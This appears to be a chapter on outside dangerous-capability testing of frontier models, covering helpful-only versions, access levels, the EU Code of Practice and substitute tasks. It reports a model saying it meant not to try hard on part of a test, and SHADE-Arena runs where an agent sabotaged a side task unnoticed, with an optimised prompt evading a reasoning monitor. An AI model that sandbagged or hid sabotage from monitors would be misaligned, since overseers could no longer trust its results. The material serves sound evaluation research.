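A model can still refuse requests after its developer exempts an evaluator from the classifiers. Using a helpful-only version, which has no harmlessness training, avoids these refusals. Developers use these versions internally and give selected evaluators access, but do not sell them. Anthropic says its outside evaluators may test a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

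Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert testing on biological and chemical weapons and for its *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In one trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Using the helpful-only version let Anthropic estimate what someone would gain from stolen weights.

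Two distortions remain with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final model, though it expected their relevant capabilities to be similar. Anthropic also did not remove refusals completely. Another Claude model searched 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or weak effort, and researchers read those with suspicious scores. Eight transcripts, all from the 1,700 produced by the helpful-only model, showed some hesitation about harm. In six, the model considered refusing and then made a full effort. In the other two, it said it intended not to try too hard at part of the task.

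That is less than 0.5% of the helpful-only transcripts, and Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. Judging by the written reasoning, this is probably right. But Anthropic does not say what share of such cases the search would catch, and a model that held back without writing about it would have left little for the search to find.

None of the flagged transcripts showed Mythos 5 refusing a cybersecurity task, although that version had kept its harmlessness training. Turning off the classifiers therefore seems to have been enough for these tests, but it was far from enough for GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's requests. So whether a tester needs a helpful-only model depends on the model and the subject.

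### Shown reasoning and fine-tuning

Outside evaluators get access to raw reasoning through individual agreements, such as those METR and Apollo Research have had. Anthropic's results on SHADE-Arena illustrate the value of seeing this reasoning. The test has an agent carry out a harmful side task alongside its main one while a second model monitors it. Mythos 5 completed the side task unnoticed in 14.4% of runs when the monitor could see only its visible output, and in close to zero when the monitor could also read its reasoning.

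However, this advantage depended on the prompt. Anthropic used an automated search to find a prompt that made the model harder to catch. The prompt it found forced the model's reasoning into a rigid template with no room to discuss the side task, and the rate of undetected sabotage rose to 9.2%, even with the reasoning visible.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the tester chooses, goes further than any of these routes. A tester can use it to train away refusals or teach the model an unfamiliar task format. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that it gives a more reliable upper bound on capability, and note that companies have offered fine-tuning on customers' own data before. A dangerous-capability test needs a version of this service that does not filter the training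 data, which requires a special agreement.

Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out a model's best performance. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on successful examples of undetected sabotage, the model did better than it had without this training but worse than with the optimised prompt, and it declined the side task more often. A tester with fine-tuning access should still try good prompts and report the best result from either method.

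### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Both companies relaxed some of the filters outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic's researchers wanted to study the models themselves, and without this step they could not have told whether good behavior came from the model or from the filters.

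Bowman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, along with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. A Claude-based agent played the user in long simulated conversations, and another Claude model scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with plainly harmful requests, including planning attacks, while o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's best models. The filters would have hidden some of that difference. They note that OpenAI's other safeguards might prevent much of the harmful behaviour in practice, so the results apply to the models rather than to ChatGPT.

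The access was still incomplete. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because its tools did not work well with that model's interface. It also ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and used a Claude model for scoring. For reasons like these, Bowman and colleagues offered broad impressions instead of precise comparisons.

Still, two direct competitors lifted some safeguards for each other and published the findings, which is good evidence that commercial secrecy does not rule out this kind of testing. It is weaker evidence that others could get the same terms, because each company had a frontier model to offer in exchange and a university does not.

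### Three levels of access

People who negotiate access have lacked common terms for what they want. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which cover the information and time evaluators get as well as the model itself.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning, classifiers on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
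| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, classifier responses | Also tool and sampling configurations, detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity, custom training objectives, full access to the classifiers | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

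AL1 is called *black-box* access because the evaluator sees only what goes in and what comes out. The name is misleading for readers used to commercial interfaces, since AL1 already removes blocks and most model refusals, and reveals the reasoning those interfaces hide. AL2 restores log-probabilities and control over sampling, so a tester with AL2 would avoid nearly all the distortions of a commercial interface without seeing inside the model. Someone who tests the public service after release has less access than AL1, the lowest level.

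The access levels are not entirely consistent. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as minimal information, but its safeguard details include the design and error rates of the filters, which they class elsewhere as substantial. They also say that AL1 evaluators lack the time to design their own tests, although AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days. The individual items are therefore more useful than the level numbers in a request to a developer.

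Current practice does not meet even the lowest level. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that this is enough time to find obvious problems, but usually not to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The strongest formal support for wider access is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups whose chairs included Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may instead show this in another way, and the European Commission could enforce the rules from August 2, 2026.

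The Code asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues pick out the more concrete terms:

- Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, calls for outside evaluators to have the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with their reasoning.
- Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, evaluators also get the system prompt, training data and past test results.
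- Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluations. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* encyclopedia article, a signatory is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Measure 3.5 describes almost exactly the access a capability tester needs, but it applies after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that signatories probably have to offer the same access for full risk assessments before release, since the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. A developer could reply that an unreleased model is a more valuable secret. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for such disagreements, and they present the match between their three levels and the Code's standards as their own reading.

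The Code also lets developers choose their evaluators. It can help a chosen evaluator insist on a helpful-only model and four weeks of testing, but it gives research groups that weren't chosen no clear claim to either.

### Publishing results before and after mitigations

Better access helps readers only if the results show which version of the model the evaluator tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues propose a way to do this in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), which Charnock and colleagues cite. Developers would publish two results for each dangerous-capability evaluation, one for the model without its safeguards and one with them.

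Suppose two models both score 10% on an exploit-writing test with their safeguards on, but without safeguards the first scores 12% and the second 85%. If the filters fail or someone steals the weights, the first model is still fairly harmless by this measure, but the second is not. Readers can't see this difference in a report that gives only the 10% scores.

"Before mitigations" can mean different things, because safeguards come in layers. A useful report would give separate scores for the helpful-only model, the trained model without classifiers, and the deployed service. The difference between the first two scores shows the effect of trained refusals, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the classifiers. If the service has a fallback model, the report should also include that model's own score.

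Anthropic's system card makes clear which version each result describes, but its main table of capability results gives scores for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on only four benchmarks. For cybersecurity, where the difference matters most, readers have to rely on the inferred match with Opus 4.8.

If a developer publishes a high score for the unprotected model, attackers learn that the filters are worth breaking. This is a real but modest risk, since an overall percentage contains no working exploit and developers already advertise their models' abilities. The test transcripts are much more sensitive, but the developer can withhold them and still publish both scores.

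### Harmless tasks that need the same skill

Testers without special access can look for a task that needs the same skill but does not trigger the safeguards. Anthropic used this approach even though it had the unrestricted model. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a fungal disease. This takes much of the same expertise as more dangerous biology, but nothing in the task would make Mythos 5 refuse.

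Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and considered this its strongest single piece of evidence on whether the model could replace scarce experts. But with only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. There was also no round without AI to show how far ahead the specialists would normally have been. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, but nobody measured this.

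For its automated tests, Anthropic used RNA design and predicting which virus shells would assemble properly. Mythos 5 refused neither task. The classifiers could still block both for an outside tester using Fable 5, because they react to biology as a subject. Such a tester needs tasks less related to biology, such as designing a materials science experiment, but the less related the task is, the weaker the inference about the model's ability in biology.

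A model's result on a harmless task indicates how it would perform on a dangerous one only if the result reflects the skill both tasks share and that skill is what limits performance on the dangerous task. Anthropic's own scores show that the second condition can fail badly.

| Model | Ordinary programming (SWE-bench Verified) | Full Firefox exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 70.8% |
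| Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 88.4% |

The programming test puts the models in the right order but gives almost no idea of how much they differ. A tester who knew both scores for Opus 4.8 but only the programming score for Mythos 5 could estimate the missing exploit rate with the odds method from the section on missing answers. That method assumes that the odds of success for Mythos 5 are higher than those for Opus 4.8 by the same factor on both tests. The factor is 2.7 for programming, which would predict an exploit rate of about 21%, whereas the actual rate is 88.4%.

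One likely reason is that an exploit needs many steps in a row to go right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. A modest gain in basic skill can therefore greatly increase the dangerous ability while barely changing the score on an easy programming test.

Substitute tasks should be as long and as hard as the real ones. In place of exploit-writing, a tester might ask for a difficult repair to a large program, where the repair takes a similar number of steps and the same tools. The tester can check the match by running both tasks on several models without filters and seeing how well scores on one predict scores on the other. Success on a good substitute is evidence that the model has the shared skill, but failure is weak evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, because the real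 task may depend on something the substitute leaves out.

### Open-weight models without refusals

Testers can also keep the dangerous task and use an open-weight model instead. Some further training can remove most of the model's refusals. No provider's classifier blocks the outputs, and the tester can also see the reasoning and log-probabilities and control the sampling settings.

Testing an open model measures that model directly, which is useful in itself because criminals can download it too, but the tester has to infer from the result how a closed model would perform. If the open model completes a task, and the closed model does better on every related harmless test, the closed model can probably complete the task too. The tester learns almost nothing about a stronger closed model if the open one fails. Someone who had tested Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Mythos 5 on the Firefox exploits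 would have found a success rate below 10%.

Removing refusals can damage the model or leave some hesitation behind, as it did in Anthropic's helpful-only version. Testers should check for damage by running the same harmless tasks before and after the change, and for hesitation by searching the model's reasoning. They also have to secure the modified model and its outputs, which others could misuse.

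Adversarial prompting, or trying to trick the safeguarded model into answering, is an unreliable measure of full capability.

### Objections to wider access

Developers have good reasons to be careful, because an evaluator could leak secrets, for example by using log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, or by carrying know-how from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the weights on their own servers and use temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. The concern is weaker still for the most basic requests, such as turning off a classifier, which gives the evaluator more text from the model but reveals little about how the developer built it.

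Misuse is the more serious worry. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Vetting reduces that risk, but even an honest evaluator can lose control of the model. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for testing when the Hugging Face incident happened. It warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, before that incident, that existing measures could probably manage the dangers of wider access. This now looks too confident for agents that can attack computer systems. OpenAI advises customers to isolate work with reduced-safeguard models from the internet and from sensitive systems, and an outside evaluator should have to show that it can do this.

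Access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may change during a 20-day test, leaving the evaluator with results for a version that nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated contact person and standard terms to save time. Deeper access can shorten the test, since one reply with log-probabilities can replace thousands of repeated runs.

Evaluators' dependence on the developer is harder to fix. The developer usually decides who gets access, for how long and on what terms, so an evaluator that wants continued access has a reason to soften its criticism. Access can also end suddenly for reasons that neither side controls. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic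 could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Mythos 5's vetted partners. Evaluators should save their raw results as they go and finish the most important tasks first.

Evaluators also need to protect their private tests, which are useful only while nobody who builds models has seen them. The ARC Prize Foundation refused to run its private reasoning test on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days. Even if Anthropic never trained on the questions, the foundation would have had to trust the company's promises and security. Anthropic needs to keep requests for a time because some misuse becomes visible only across many of them.

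The programmes that lift safeguards tend to make this conflict worse. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI's Trusted Access does not automatically include zero data retention. A tester with secret cybersecurity questions may therefore have to either accept blocked answers or let the provider store the questions. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control, which could satisfy both the company and the tester. Until that is widely available, a tester can split the private questions at random, test the model on one part, retire that part, and keep the rest for later tests.
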